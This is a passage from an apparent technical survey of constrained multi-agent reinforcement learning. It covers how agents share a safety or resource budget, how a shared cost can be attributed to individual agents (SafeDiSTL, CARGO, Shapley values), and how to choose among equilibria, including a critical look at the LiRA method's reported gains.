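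*Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Safe Dec-PG, an early attempt to keep to the limit without a central controller. Each agent holds a copy of the whole group's policy parameters. It averages this copy with its neighbours' copies and adjusts it using its private rewards and costs. The agents also exchange running estimates of how the whole group should change its policies.

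Lu and colleagues prove that the method approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policies bring no further improvement, though much better policies may exist. The number of updates needed grows as 1/(error)⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. In their main experiment, five agents moved to separate landmarks while trying not to collide. Agents trained with the method scored much better on safety than agents trained without constraints, and did about equally well on the task.

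*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) lets agents keep their policies private. Each agent averages its multipliers and the weights of its critic with those of its neighbours. The critic estimates the group's combined reward and penalty. The critic updates fastest, the policies more slowly and the multipliers slowest, so the multipliers stay nearly constant while the policies update. As the step sizes shrink, the agents' multipliers converge to a common value.

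Agents can agree on a multiplier and still exceed the limit. The algorithm keeps the multipliers within a fixed range, and Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the constraints hold if the final value lies strictly inside that range. A multiplier at the top of the range may be stuck below the level needed to meet the limit, as it was at 15 for the large buildings. There may also be a duality gap. Kahe and Kebriaei's bound on the distance from the best solution includes the size of the largest possible multipliers, so it stays large even if the gap is zero and the policies are exact.

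Kahe and Kebriaei tested the method on five simulated firms that chose how much to produce under a shared limit on a price-based cost. The firms' multipliers converged, and violations stayed near zero.

These methods need far more information than consensus on multipliers does:

| Method | Message to a neighbour | What each agent must observe | Agents in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus on multipliers | 1 number | Its own state and cost | Up to 1,000 |
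| Distributed primal-dual method | 21 numbers | The full state and everyone's actions | 5 |
| Safe Dec-PG | About 10,000 numbers | The full state and everyone's actions | 5 |

The message sizes depend on the networks and critics used in the experiments. For Safe Dec-PG, they also grow with the number of agents, because each copy contains every agent's policy. The primal-dual method avoids this, but its critic still has to evaluate joint actions, and five firms with ten production levels each have 100,000 possible joint actions.

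*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) reduces this burden by having agents exchange messages only with others in range. Its neural network combines any number of messages into an output of fixed size, so a policy trained with a few agents can also run in a larger group. But the method uses per-agent limits, so a designer would still have to divide a shared budget among the agents first.

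### Very large populations

When a population is large and its members are alike, each agent has a tiny effect on the whole. A mean-field approximation therefore replaces the individual agents with one representative agent and the distribution of the population over states and actions. The size of the resulting problem does not depend on the number of agents.

Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024), in *Mean-Field Approximation of Cooperative Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (CMARL)*, prove that the approximation also works with constraints. For N agents with |X| possible states and |U| possible actions each, the error in the average reward is at most a constant times

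(√|X| + √|U|) / √N

With a hundred times as many agents, this bound is therefore a tenth as large. A policy that just meets the limit in the simplified problem could exceed it in a finite population, so Mondal and colleagues tighten the limit by a margin that shrinks at the same rate as the bound. They prove that if N is large enough, the resulting policy keeps the finite population's expected discounted cost within the original limit.

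The theorem assumes that all agents follow the same rules and that each can see how the population is distributed over states. It also requires a low enough discount factor, particularly if the population strongly influences each agent. The amount of computation doesn't grow with N, but it is still large. The number of samples the learning algorithm needs grows as 1/(error)⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many samples.

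## Working out whose actions caused a shared cost

A penalty per unit of cost works well when each agent's cost can be measured separately. If three robots carry a load into a wall, the collision produces a single cost, and the simplest rule subtracts all of it from every robot's reward. Cost attribution instead divides the cost among the agents according to how much each one influenced it.

*SafeDiSTL*, which Zheng, Singh and Mangharam published in October 2026, shows how a shared penalty can go wrong. Three warehouse robots are pushing a large load towards an obstacle. To get past, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the load hits the obstacle and all three receive the same penalty, the two that were right to push forward learn to do so less. The third gets no sign that its own action matters most. Their corrections conflict, and the team can deadlock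 in front of the obstacle.

A common penalty is correct on average. Over enough runs, an action that has no effect on the cost leads to the same average penalty as its alternatives, so the agent has no reason to change it. But this can take a very large number of runs. If N agents cause independent costs of similar size, the correlation between one agent's own cost and the total is 1/√N. In a team of 100, this is 0.1, and the other 99 agents account for 99% of the variation in the penalty. Shared rewards have the same problem. *Policy Gradient With Value Function Approximation* (2018) notes that a standard actor-critic method converges slowly in large teams that learn from one global reward.

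### Changing one agent's action

One way to isolate an agent's influence is to ask what the cost would have been if that agent alone had acted differently:

effect of i = C(actual actions) − C(same actions, but with i's action replaced)

The replacement can be a default action, or the agent can be removed. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues remove the agent to calculate rewards for robots covering landmarks. Each robot's reward is the difference between the team's coverage with it and without it. For collisions, they skip this comparison and assign each collision to the two robots involved.

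COMA, a 2018 method for shared rewards, compares the predicted result of an agent's action with the average predicted result of the actions its policy might have chosen, while the other agents' actions stay the same. This average doesn't depend on what the agent did, so subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. COMA needs a central critic that can predict the result of any joint action, but in a large team, training covers so few joint actions that the critic has to extrapolate to nearly all of them.

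These effects generally don't add up to the cost. For the two cars at the unprotected junction, removing either one prevents the crash, so each gets the full blame. If two machines each draw enough power to blow a fuse, the fuse still blows if either one is removed, so neither gets any blame.

Long tasks raise a further problem, because if one agent had acted differently, the others would have reacted. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study a simulated patient whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat together. The treatment fails, but it would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and chosen a different treatment. About 46% of the override's effect comes from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and the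 rest from changes in the patient's condition.

Such estimates require assumptions as well as data. For example, if two treatments each cure half of all patients, the same patients might recover with either one, or each treatment might cure exactly the patients the other doesn't. If each patient gets only one treatment, the records look the same in both cases. But switching treatments would have helped none of the uncured patients in the first case and all of them in the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume that the random influences are independent, and they restrict what outcomes the same influences could have produced under a different action. A designer who trains agents in a simulator can avoid part of this difficulty by replaying a run with the same random numbers.

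### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, produces shares that add up to the total cost. Each agent's share is the amount it adds to the cost when the agents join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders.

Suppose again that the first two learners share a transformer that can carry 9 units, and that they use 10 and 7. The cost is the excess over 9. Alone, the first learner would exceed the limit by 1 unit and the second would not. Together they exceed it by 8.

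| Order of joining | Added by the first | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 1 | 7 |
| Second, then first | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The shares add up to 8, whereas removing one learner at a time would give 8 and 7.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley values to divide among the agents the part of an effect that passes through later actions. They prove that no other method meets all their requirements, one of which is that the agents' contributions add up to that part of the effect. The method is meant to explain finished runs, not to train agents.

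The exact calculation needs the cost for every possible group of agents. There are 4 groups for two agents, 1,024 for ten and about a million for twenty, so larger problems require sampling. The designer also has to decide what an absent agent would have done. This is easy for electricity, because an absent agent uses none. It is harder for three robots carrying a load, because if one were absent, the other two might drop it.

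### Measuring sensitivity

A third approach is to compute how much the cost would change if an agent changed its action very slightly, which is the derivative of the cost with respect to the action. With a differentiable model of the environment, one backward pass through a recorded run gives the derivatives for every agent and every step.

| Method | What it needs | Work for N agents | Do the shares add up? |
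|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one agent's action | The cost after each replacement | At least N extra evaluations | Not in general |
| Shapley value | The cost for every group of agents | Up to 2ᴺ evaluations | Yes |
| Sensitivity | Derivatives through the environment | One backward pass | Only after rescaling |

A derivative takes little compute but only describes the effect of small changes. If a load is 10 centimetres inside a wall, the derivative shows which pushes would have slightly reduced the overlap, but not which decision would have avoided the wall.

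### Large populations of interchangeable agents

Ling, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, worked on attributing constraint violations to individual agents before *SafeDiSTL* did. They found that standard Lagrangian methods, which work well for one agent, do badly in large groups because they don't identify the agents that contribute most to a violation.

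Their solution applies when a shared cost depends on how many agents are present and not on which ones, as with the danger in a crowded shipping lane. Ships of the same type in the same situation then have the same influence. If 1,000 identical ships move among 20 zones at one of three speeds, an algorithm has to assess 60 combinations of zone and speed instead of 1,000 separate ships. In Ling and colleagues' tests on maritime traffic and vehicle routing, the method kept violations low and needed much less training data than the best earlier methods.

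In the mean-field approach of Mondal and colleagues, all agents follow one policy, so no individual agent can be singled out. Neither approach suits the three robots, because each robot's influence depends on its exact position.

### How SafeDiSTL divides a violation

*SafeDiSTL* starts from a rule written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for requirements about behavior over time, such as "the load never touches an obstacle". It then calculates the rule's robustness, a margin that is positive if a run obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't.

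The team's cost at each step is the amount by which its violation exceeds the previous peak, so the costs add up to the peak violation. For example, overlaps of 1, 3, 2 and 4 centimetres at successive steps give costs of 1, 2, 0 and 1.

The method then divides each step's cost in three stages:

1. It differentiates the robustness of the whole run with respect to every action. The sensitivity zᵢₜ is the size of the derivative for agent i at step t.
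2. It turns the sensitivities at each step into weights that add up to one: wᵢₜ = zᵢₜ / Σⱼ zⱼₜ.
3. It charges agent i the amount N · (cost at step t) · wᵢₜ.

Suppose the cost at one step is 2 centimetres and the three robots' sensitivities are 6, 1 and 1. The weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the robots' charges are 4.5, 0.75 and 0.75. Their average is 2, the same as if each robot had received the full common penalty.

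The charge occurs at the step where the peak rises, although the mistake may have come earlier. A critic that predicts each agent's future charges carries the signal back to earlier decisions.

The multiplier still depends on the undivided cost, so poor attribution can blame the wrong robot but can't hide a violation from the multiplier.

The derivative holds the other agents' recorded actions fixed, so it ignores how they would have reacted. In the medical example, nearly half of the effect came through such reactions. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving the total cost does not make the learning signal correct on average. The common penalty does make it correct on average, but the signal is noisier than with attribution.

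Another weakness is that the sensitivity measures the size of an influence but not its direction. A robot that pulls the load away from the wall can receive the same charge as one that pushes it toward the wall. The charge only determines the size of each robot's penalty, so the robot must still learn by trial and error which way to push.

### What the experiments show

Zheng and colleagues trained every method with six random seeds and the same number of simulated steps. In the transport task, three robots pushed a package around one to three obstacles, and the researchers tested each trained team from 500 starts per setting. A run counted as a safe success if the package reached the goal and always kept the required clearance.

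| Obstacles | Method | Reached the goal | Kept the clearance | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |
| 1 | Same method, equal shares | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| 1 | MAPPO, no limit | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | SafeDiSTL | 13.1% | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| 3 | Same method, equal shares | 0.0% | 62.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 17.1% | 21.2% | 2.2% |
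| 3 | MAPPO, no limit | 17.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL's safe success rate was five times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, which did no better than a method that ignores the limit. With two obstacles, the rates were 16.2% for SafeDiSTL and 4.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. With three, SafeDiSTL kept the required clearance less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its lead in safe success was small compared with the variation between seeds. MACPO never reached the goal in any setting.

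The rows with equal shares are a better test of attribution than the MAPPO-Lagrangian rows, because MAPPO-Lagrangian also used a different cost and trained a separate policy for each robot. Teams with equal shares usually avoided the obstacles but almost never delivered the package, which is consistent with the deadlock explanation. Changing the optimizer that adjusts the multiplier raised their safe success rate with one obstacle to 5.6%, so part of the failure came from tuning, but this rate is still far below 35.6%.

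In the navigation task, where four robots must stay in radio contact, SafeDiSTL reached 43.9% safe success and MAPPO-Lagrangian 32.8%, although the robots trained with MAPPO-Lagrangian stayed connected slightly more often (56.6% of runs against 54.7%). When blame was shared equally, the robots reached the goal in 54% of runs but stayed connected in only 2.6%, so this method doesn't always lead to excessive caution.

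The traffic results are less favourable to attribution. Six regions controlled how many vehicles they sent into a shared centre, which could hold about 8,800 before flow almost stopped. The table gives each result as a percentage of MAPPO's result without a limit.

| Method | Completed trips | Time above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDiSTL | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Same method, equal shares | 78.6% | 0.5% |
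| MACPO | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 42.5% | 0.9% |

SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, but splitting the cost equally led to even more trips, with little difference in overload. The advantage over the two older methods must therefore come from something other than attribution, perhaps from penalizing only new peaks. Attribution didn't help, plausibly because the six regions have similar roles and every vehicle they admit adds to the same count, so equal shares are already roughly right.

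All the SafeDiSTL results come from simulators that provide exact derivatives. These can be hard to obtain when objects touch and slide. Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating them by changing each action slightly and rerunning the simulation. In the transport task, with three robots, two force components each and 500 steps, this would take about 3,000 extra runs per training episode.

### Causing a cost and being able to reduce it

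The agent that caused most of a cost isn't necessarily the one that should change most. When the three learners exceed their budget by 9 units, the Shapley value attributes 4.17, 3.17 and 1.67 units of the excess to them. But the best split of the budget gives them 7, 4 and 1 units, which cuts each learner's use by 3. Cutting in proportion to their Shapley values would give a welfare of 67.4, compared with 69 for the best split. A shared price leads each learner to cut 3 units without working out who caused the excess.

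*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) makes a related distinction for automated cars that merge onto a motorway among human drivers. The car in danger of a collision may not have caused the danger, and a car may have had no safer option. The method therefore measures avoidable risk. For each action a car could take, a generative model produces eight possible futures over the next five steps, and the estimated risk is the average cost of the worst two. The car's responsibility χ is the extra risk of its actual action compared with a safer version of its current policy, summed over the cars it affects. If all its options were equally risky, χ is zero.

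When a planned policy update would break a safety limit, the method asks each car to reduce its risk by

min( 2χ / (1 + χ), half of the largest reduction possible in one update )

The first term depends on what the car caused, and the second depends on what it can change. If the cars can't meet all these requests together, the algorithm scales the requests down and, if necessary, drops them, but it keeps the safety limits.

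CARGO also keeps the direction of influence, so a car earns extra reward for making another car's helpful action more likely and loses reward for making it less likely.

Teng and colleagues trained each version with three seeds and tested it on 100 episodes per seed. In the densest traffic, treating all cars as equally responsible lowered the average speed from 22.0 to 13.9 metres per second and the share of successful merges from 31% to 13%. Crashes rose from 4.7% to 6.7% of episodes, but this difference was within the variation between seeds. Equal responsibility mainly made traffic slower, much as it kept the robots from delivering their package. In medium traffic, successful merges fell only from 50.7% to 49.7%.

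These tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from measuring responsibility and how much comes from capping each request at what a car can achieve. CARGO would also need changes before it could enforce a shared budget, because each car has its own cost limit.

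## Choosing who gives way when several outcomes meet the limit

Agents with their own rewards can settle into many stable arrangements that respect the same budget. These arrangements differ in who cuts back, and some give the group much less total reward than it could earn.

### One limit, many equilibria

A generalized Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone while staying within the shared limit. A joint policy π with C(π) ≤ d is such an equilibrium if, for every agent i,

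Jᵢ(π) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every πᵢ′ with C(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ d

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents. An agent's options shrink when the others use more of the shared budget, whereas in an ordinary Nash equilibrium each agent's options are fixed. The definition also assumes that agents never break the limit, so something else has to enforce it.

In the three-learner example, every division that adds up to 12 units and gives no learner more than it would use without a limit (10, 7 and 4 units) is an equilibrium, because a learner that uses less loses reward and one that uses more breaks the limit. There are no other equilibria, because the learners would use 21 units in total without a limit, so at least one would gain by using any units left over.

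| Units used | Value of a further unit to each | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 69 |
| 10, 2, 0 | 0, 5, 4 | 62 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 6, 3, 0 | 60 |
| 1, 7, 4 | 9, 0, 0 | 42 |

All four rows use exactly 12 units. Welfare is 82.5 minus half the sum of the squared cuts, so it is lowest when the first learner makes the whole cut of 9 units and highest when each learner cuts 3. Meeting the limit therefore does little to determine who makes the cuts or how high welfare is. Hall, Nax and Bolognani explain in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* (2026) that most algorithms find some equilibrium, and which one depends on where they start.

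### Fixing the ratios between multipliers

At an equilibrium, each agent behaves as if it faced its own penalty per unit of the resource, called its multiplier. For a learner that uses some of the resource, the multiplier equals the value of one more unit, aᵢ − xᵢ, which in this example is also the size of its cut. In 1965, J. B. Rosen proposed fixing the ratios between the agents' multipliers in advance, which gives a normalized equilibrium. Under suitable conditions, each set of ratios determines exactly one equilibrium. With ratios of 2 : 1 : 1, the learners cut their use by 4.5, 2.25 and 2.25 units, and welfare is 67.3.

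The variational equilibrium is the normalized equilibrium in which all multipliers are equal. *First-Order Algorithms for Nonlinear Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2022) traces the idea to economic models in which everyone faces the same price for a resource. Training every agent on r − λ·c with a common λ makes the multipliers equal, so a designer who does this has already chosen among the equilibria, perhaps without noticing.

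*The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) shows that the variational equilibrium maximizes the sum of rewards if each agent's reward depends only on its own allocation. In these separable problems, it is a good choice for the group, as the common multiplier of 3 was for the three learners.

Other equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose two agents share one unit, which is worth 1 to the first agent and 100 to the second. Giving the whole unit to the first agent is an equilibrium, but it achieves only 1% of the possible welfare. If agents do affect each other's rewards, each one weighs the price only against its own gain. Kulkarni shows that even the variational equilibrium can then be arbitrarily inefficient.

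One of Kulkarni's remedies is a reserve price, a minimum charge that keeps out agents with little interest in the resource. At a charge of 2 per unit, the three learners would want 8, 5 and 2 units, and welfare in the worst equilibrium would be 66 (before payments) instead of 42. At a charge of 3, they would want exactly 12 units in total, so only the best division would remain. But whoever sets the charge needs to know roughly what the right price is.

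### What learners can find on their own

Most guarantees for learning such equilibria concern potential games. A potential game has a single function Φ, the potential, that changes by the same amount as an agent's expected reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Teams with a common reward are potential games, and so are separable problems, where Φ can be the sum of the rewards.

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) adds a shared limit to Markov potential games. It proves that any joint policy that maximizes the potential function Φ within the limit is a generalized Nash equilibrium. Methods that use Lagrange multipliers to enforce the limit may not find such a policy, because these games can have a duality gap.

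In their example, two agents each choose between two actions. They earn 3 if both choose the first, 4 if both choose the second, and 2 otherwise. The cost is 1 when both choose the second action, and the expected cost must be at most 1/2. The best independent policies each choose the second action 71% of the time and earn about 3.09, while the tightest upper bound from any Lagrange multiplier is 3.5. If p and q are the agents' chances of choosing the second action, every pair with p·q = 1/2 is an equilibrium, with rewards from 3 to about 3.09.

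Alatur and colleagues therefore have the agents change policies one at a time, starting from a joint policy that meets the limit. In each round, every agent works out its best policy within the limit, assuming the others keep theirs fixed, and the agent that would gain most adopts its new policy. Each change raises Φ by at least a fixed amount, and Φ is bounded above, so the process must stop.

The outcome depends on the starting point. If the three learners start from zero, the first takes 10 units, the second takes the remaining 2, and welfare is 62. If they start from 4 units each, no learner can gain by changing its use alone, so the process stops at once with a welfare of 60.

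In a test on a 4 by 4 grid, two agents were allowed an average of 0.1 collisions per run. Taking turns brought them close to that limit. When the limit is replaced with a penalty for each collision, one solution has the agents collide in every run.

*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) largely removes the coordination that taking turns requires. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and rewards, and the shared cost. If the estimated cost is low enough, every agent updates its policy to increase its own reward. Otherwise, every agent updates its policy to lower the cost. An extra term keeps each policy close to its previous version.

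The proof requires a starting policy strictly within the limit, and every such policy must have another nearby that leaves a minimum amount of slack. All agents must also run the same algorithm and share a random seed, so that they pick the same random step from each batch of updates. Jordan and colleagues simulated factories under a pollution tax and sellers in an energy market. The agents converged and met the limits approximately or on average.

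Feng, Dorothy and Fu return to Lagrange multipliers in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* (AAAI 2025). They state that there is no duality gap if every agent can bring the cost strictly below the limit whatever the others do. The two-action game above is a counterexample, since either agent can prevent the cost by choosing the first action, yet the gap is 0.41. Their proof wrongly treats the set of product policies as convex, as Khan and Subramanian's does.

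Their bound on violations fails in the same game. The algorithm lets the agents reach any equilibrium at the current price, and "both choose the second action" is an equilibrium at any price up to 2. If the agents choose this equilibrium whenever it exists, the price rises to 2, and they then alternate between always incurring the cost and never incurring it. They exceed the limit by 0.5 in half the rounds, however long training lasts.

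The condition is also hard to meet when a resource is scarce. If the first two learners use 17 units between them, the third cannot bring the total below 12. The sample bounds of Alatur and colleagues depend on a similar condition.

A different method keeps every step of training within the limit. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, study one-shot games in which each agent's options form a convex set once the others' choices are fixed, even if the joint set is not convex. A limit on the product of two agents' efforts is an example. Rosen's existence proof required a convex joint set, and Gérard Debreu's 1952 proof required that every agent always have a permitted option. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that an equilibrium exists without either condition, provided that each agent can always move back inside from the edge of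 the permitted set.

For potential games of this kind, their algorithm adds a barrier to each agent's reward:

reward of i + η · log(slack)

The logarithm falls without bound as the slack approaches zero, so with small enough steps the agents never reach the limit. In the three-learner example, the barrier gives every learner the same marginal penalty, η/slack. With η = 1, the learners would settle at 6.9, 3.9 and 0.9 units, and as η shrinks they approach the variational equilibrium. The method needs exact gradients and a start strictly within the limit, and it doesn't yet cover environments with changing states.

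The table gives the effort needed to reach a point where no agent could gain more than ε by changing alone.

| Method | Exact information | Samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues | about 1/ε rounds of turns | about 1/ε³ with a simulator that can start anywhere, 1/ε⁵ without |
| Jordan and colleagues | about 1/ε⁴ updates | about 1/ε⁷ |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | about 1/ε³ updates | no result |

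Halving ε takes 128 times as many samples when agents learn independently. Alatur and colleagues' bounds also grow with the eighth or tenth power of the length of a run.

Agents can aim directly for the variational equilibrium if the game is strongly monotone. In *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games*, Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2025) let each agent see only its own cost and the constraint's value at the actions played, while an extra player sets the multiplier. For linear constraints, they prove that the error after t steps shrinks roughly as 1/t^(1/4), or as 1/t^(1/2) if agents can evaluate their costs twice per step. The three-learner example meets their conditions, but games with neural-network policies generally do not.

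### Learning who should feel the penalty

Cao and colleagues set out to choose among equilibria by their welfare. In their October 2026 paper, two delivery robots meet at a narrow corridor, and one carries an urgent package. Either robot could yield to avoid a collision, but the one with the package would lose more by waiting. A shared collision penalty doesn't determine which robot should wait.

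Their method, Lagrangian Responsibility Allocation or LiRA, gives each agent a responsibility share ρᵢ, the fraction of the common penalty that it feels while learning. The shares add up to one, and agent i trains on

rᵢ − N·λ·ρᵢ·c

With equal shares of 1/N, the penalized reward is the usual r − λ·c. The common multiplier λ still rises and falls with the total cost, so the shares change how the penalty is divided among the agents without changing the budget.

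In the three-learner example, learner i cuts 9ρᵢ units and λ stays at 3, so a responsibility share is a share of the necessary cut. This works as long as no learner has to cut more than it wants to use. If the third learner bore all the responsibility, it would give up all 4 of its units, and the total would stay at 17 however high λ rose. LiRA can set a minimum share to keep every agent exposed to the penalty.

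Cao and colleagues prove that, in certain games, each set of positive shares selects one normalized equilibrium, which changes smoothly with the shares. As the shares change, every cost that was at its budget stays there, but welfare can vary. The theorem requires each agent's reward to be concave in its own choices, the costs to be convex, and the same limits to remain binding throughout.

The theorem does not say that unequal shares are better. In the three-learner example,

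welfare = 82.5 − 40.5 · (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + ρ₃²)

which is highest when the shares are equal. An example in the paper's appendix has the same form. Unequal shares help there only if welfare counts some agents more than others, and all four of the paper's experiments count everyone equally.

In a second example, unequal shares give higher welfare than equal ones. Two agents share one unit of each of two resources. Agent 1's use of the first resource harms agent 2, its use of the second helps agent 2, and agent 2's use has the opposite effects on agent 1. Under equal shares, each agent uses half of both resources, and welfare is −1/2. The best shares give agent 1 a quarter of the first resource and three quarters of the second, which raises welfare to −3/8. The gain comes entirely from the agents' effects on each other, which equal prices do not reflect.

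LiRA chooses the shares during training, before the agents have reached any equilibrium:

1. It makes M copies of the learners, including their policies, critics and multipliers.
2. Each copy trains for q updates with the current shares, collecting new data each time.
3. The algorithm measures each copy's welfare and estimates how it would change with the shares.
4. It adjusts the shares, discards the copies and trains the real learners for a while.

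The estimate in the third step is

E[dW/dφ] + E[W · (s₀ + s₁ + … )]

where W is the welfare after q updates and φ are the numbers that determine the shares. The first term follows the effect of the shares through the recorded updates, with the data held fixed. But different shares also lead to different policies, which collect different data. The second term corrects for this, using the derivative sₜ of the log-probability of each batch. The first batch comes from policies that the new shares haven't yet affected, so a lookahead needs at least two updates to capture this effect.

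### Where the reported gains come from

Cao and colleagues compared LiRA with equal shares and with a method that learns a separate multiplier for each agent. The table shows means and standard deviations over three training seeds, or six for driving.

| Task | Measure | Budget | Equal shares | Separate multipliers | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 buildings | Welfare (thousands) | | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −16.87 ± 3.04 | −14.51 ± 1.66 |
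| | Grid excess (kWh) | 28.76 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.44 ± 5.97 | 28.73 ± 7.48 |
| 400 products | Welfare (millions) | | −596.31 ± 5.00 | −597.27 ± 3.76 | −591.36 ± 4.48 |
| | Rejections, link 1 (millions) | 20.35 | 21.51 ± 0.25 | 21.56 ± 0.23 | 21.30 ± 0.18 |
| | Rejections, link 2 (thousands) | 32.69 | 27.71 ± 2.31 | 27.54 ± 2.21 | 28.68 ± 0.90 |
| 7 harvesters | Welfare | | 42.73 ± 12.22 | 44.73 ± 3.79 | 50.27 ± 2.53 |
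| | Shared cost | 68 | 33.24 ± 10.08 | 33.38 ± 5.18 | 36.82 ± 2.40 |
| 4 cars | Welfare | | 49.72 ± 22.20 | 60.94 ± 13.45 | 64.26 ± 19.98 |
| | Safety events per 1,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.017 ± 0.343 | 1.337 ± 1.466 | 0.890 ± 0.407 |

LiRA has the highest average welfare in every task, exceeding equal shares by 0.8% to 29%. If the runs were independent, these leads would be only 1.0 to 1.3 standard errors. The methods used matching seeds, so the differences may be more consistent than this implies, but three seeds are very few.

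Each building earns reward for its own comfort, and the buildings affect each other only through the grid cap. Equal multipliers should therefore already maximize the sum of their rewards once the agents have finished learning. Cao and colleagues' analysis of one seed suggests that they hadn't finished. With equal shares, the first building was too cold for 314 of 719 steps and the second for 232. Both could have gained comfort and saved electricity by cooling less, which no agent could do at an equilibrium.

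LiRA gave these two buildings shares of 0.395 and 0.387, and gave 0.218 to the third, which tended to be too warm. The first two then cooled less, and the first building accounted for 4.43 thousand of the 4.88 thousand points gained. The larger penalty corrected a mistake in the buildings' policies, so the gain is not evidence that LiRA found a better equilibrium.

The learners trained on only 300 batches of 12 steps, about five episodes of data, so they had little chance to correct the mistake themselves. LiRA's lookaheads used a further 8,640 steps, more than twice as many as the training, while equal shares need no lookaheads. Longer training with equal shares might have achieved the same result.

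The gain also depends on LiRA's settings. Cao and colleagues tried six neighbouring combinations of lookahead length, number of copies and step size, using the same three seeds. All six exceeded the grid budget on average, and three had lower welfare than equal shares. Average welfare over all seven settings, including the main one, is −17.26, slightly worse than equal shares. Even the main setting met the budget only on average. Its mean was 28.73 kWh with a standard deviation of 7.48 over three seeds, so at least one seed must have reached about 33 kWh.

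**Products.** All three methods exceeded the budget for the first warehouse link, LiRA by 4.7% and equal shares by 5.7%. LiRA did somewhat better on both profit and the violated limit, after only 50 updates. But the theorem compares outcomes that meet the limit, so it doesn't apply to these results.

**Harvesters.** The shared cost was only about half its budget, and LiRA's gain came with a higher cost. When a limit has this much slack, the multiplier falls to zero, so the shares have no effect. They could have mattered only while a penalty was still restraining the agents, presumably early in training. Removing the penalty might have worked just as well, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline.

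The theoretical case for unequal shares is strongest in the car task, because the cars affect one another's progress. This task also shows the largest gain over equal shares, and LiRA is the only method whose average stays within the safety limit. However, welfare varied between seeds by more than that gain, and LiRA's lead over separate multipliers is only 5%.

### Whether the largest sum is fair

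Several works on these games recommend equal multipliers as the fair choice. *A distributed algorithm for average aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) calls the resulting equilibrium the fairest of the normalized equilibria because the agents share the burden equally. *Hierarchical Variational Inequality Problem for Noncooperative Game-Theoretic Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2025) also describes it as fairer.

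In the three-learner example, each learner cuts 3 units and loses 4.5 in reward, so the burden is equal in one sense. But that loss is 9% of what the first learner would have earned without a limit and 56% of what the third would have. A different rule could give each learner the same fraction, here 4/7, of the amount it would use without a limit.

| Division | First | Second | Third | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
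| No limit | 50 | 24.5 | 8 | 82.5 |
| Equal multipliers | 45.5 | 20 | 3.5 | 69 |
| Same fraction of the amount wanted | 40.8 | 20 | 6.5 | 67.3 |
| Equal amounts | 32 | 20 | 8 | 60 |

All three divisions that meet the limit are equilibria. Under the proportional rule, every learner keeps 82% of the reward it would earn without the limit, and the group's welfare is only 2.4% below its best possible level.

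Hall and colleagues make the more basic objection that equal multipliers are meaningful only if a unit of reward means the same thing for every agent. Multiplying one agent's reward by a constant leaves the set of generalized Nash equilibria unchanged, but it moves the variational equilibrium. If the first learner's reward counts three times as much, equal multipliers give the learners 8.7, 3.1 and 0.1 units. This allocation may be right if the factor of three reflects a real need, such as an electric car's urgent trip, but it is hard to justify if the first learner merely reported larger numbers.

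They propose first choosing a measure of fairness, based on which comparisons between agents make sense, and then finding the equilibrium that scores best on it. For games with a single shared limit, they search over normalized equilibria, as LiRA does. LiRA's welfare objective could in principle be replaced by such a measure, but Cao and colleagues tested only the sum.

Maximizing the sum is easiest to defend when one owner collects all the rewards, as with 400 products in one company's warehouses. When the agents act for different people, those who gain can compensate those who give way. Suppose the learners pay 3 per unit and share the proceeds of 36 equally. They end up with 36.5, 20 and 12.5, so two are better off than under an equal split and the third is no worse off. LiRA's penalties exist only in the training signal, so an agent that gives way under a large share receives nothing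 in return.

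## Free-riding and overuse when learners serve themselves

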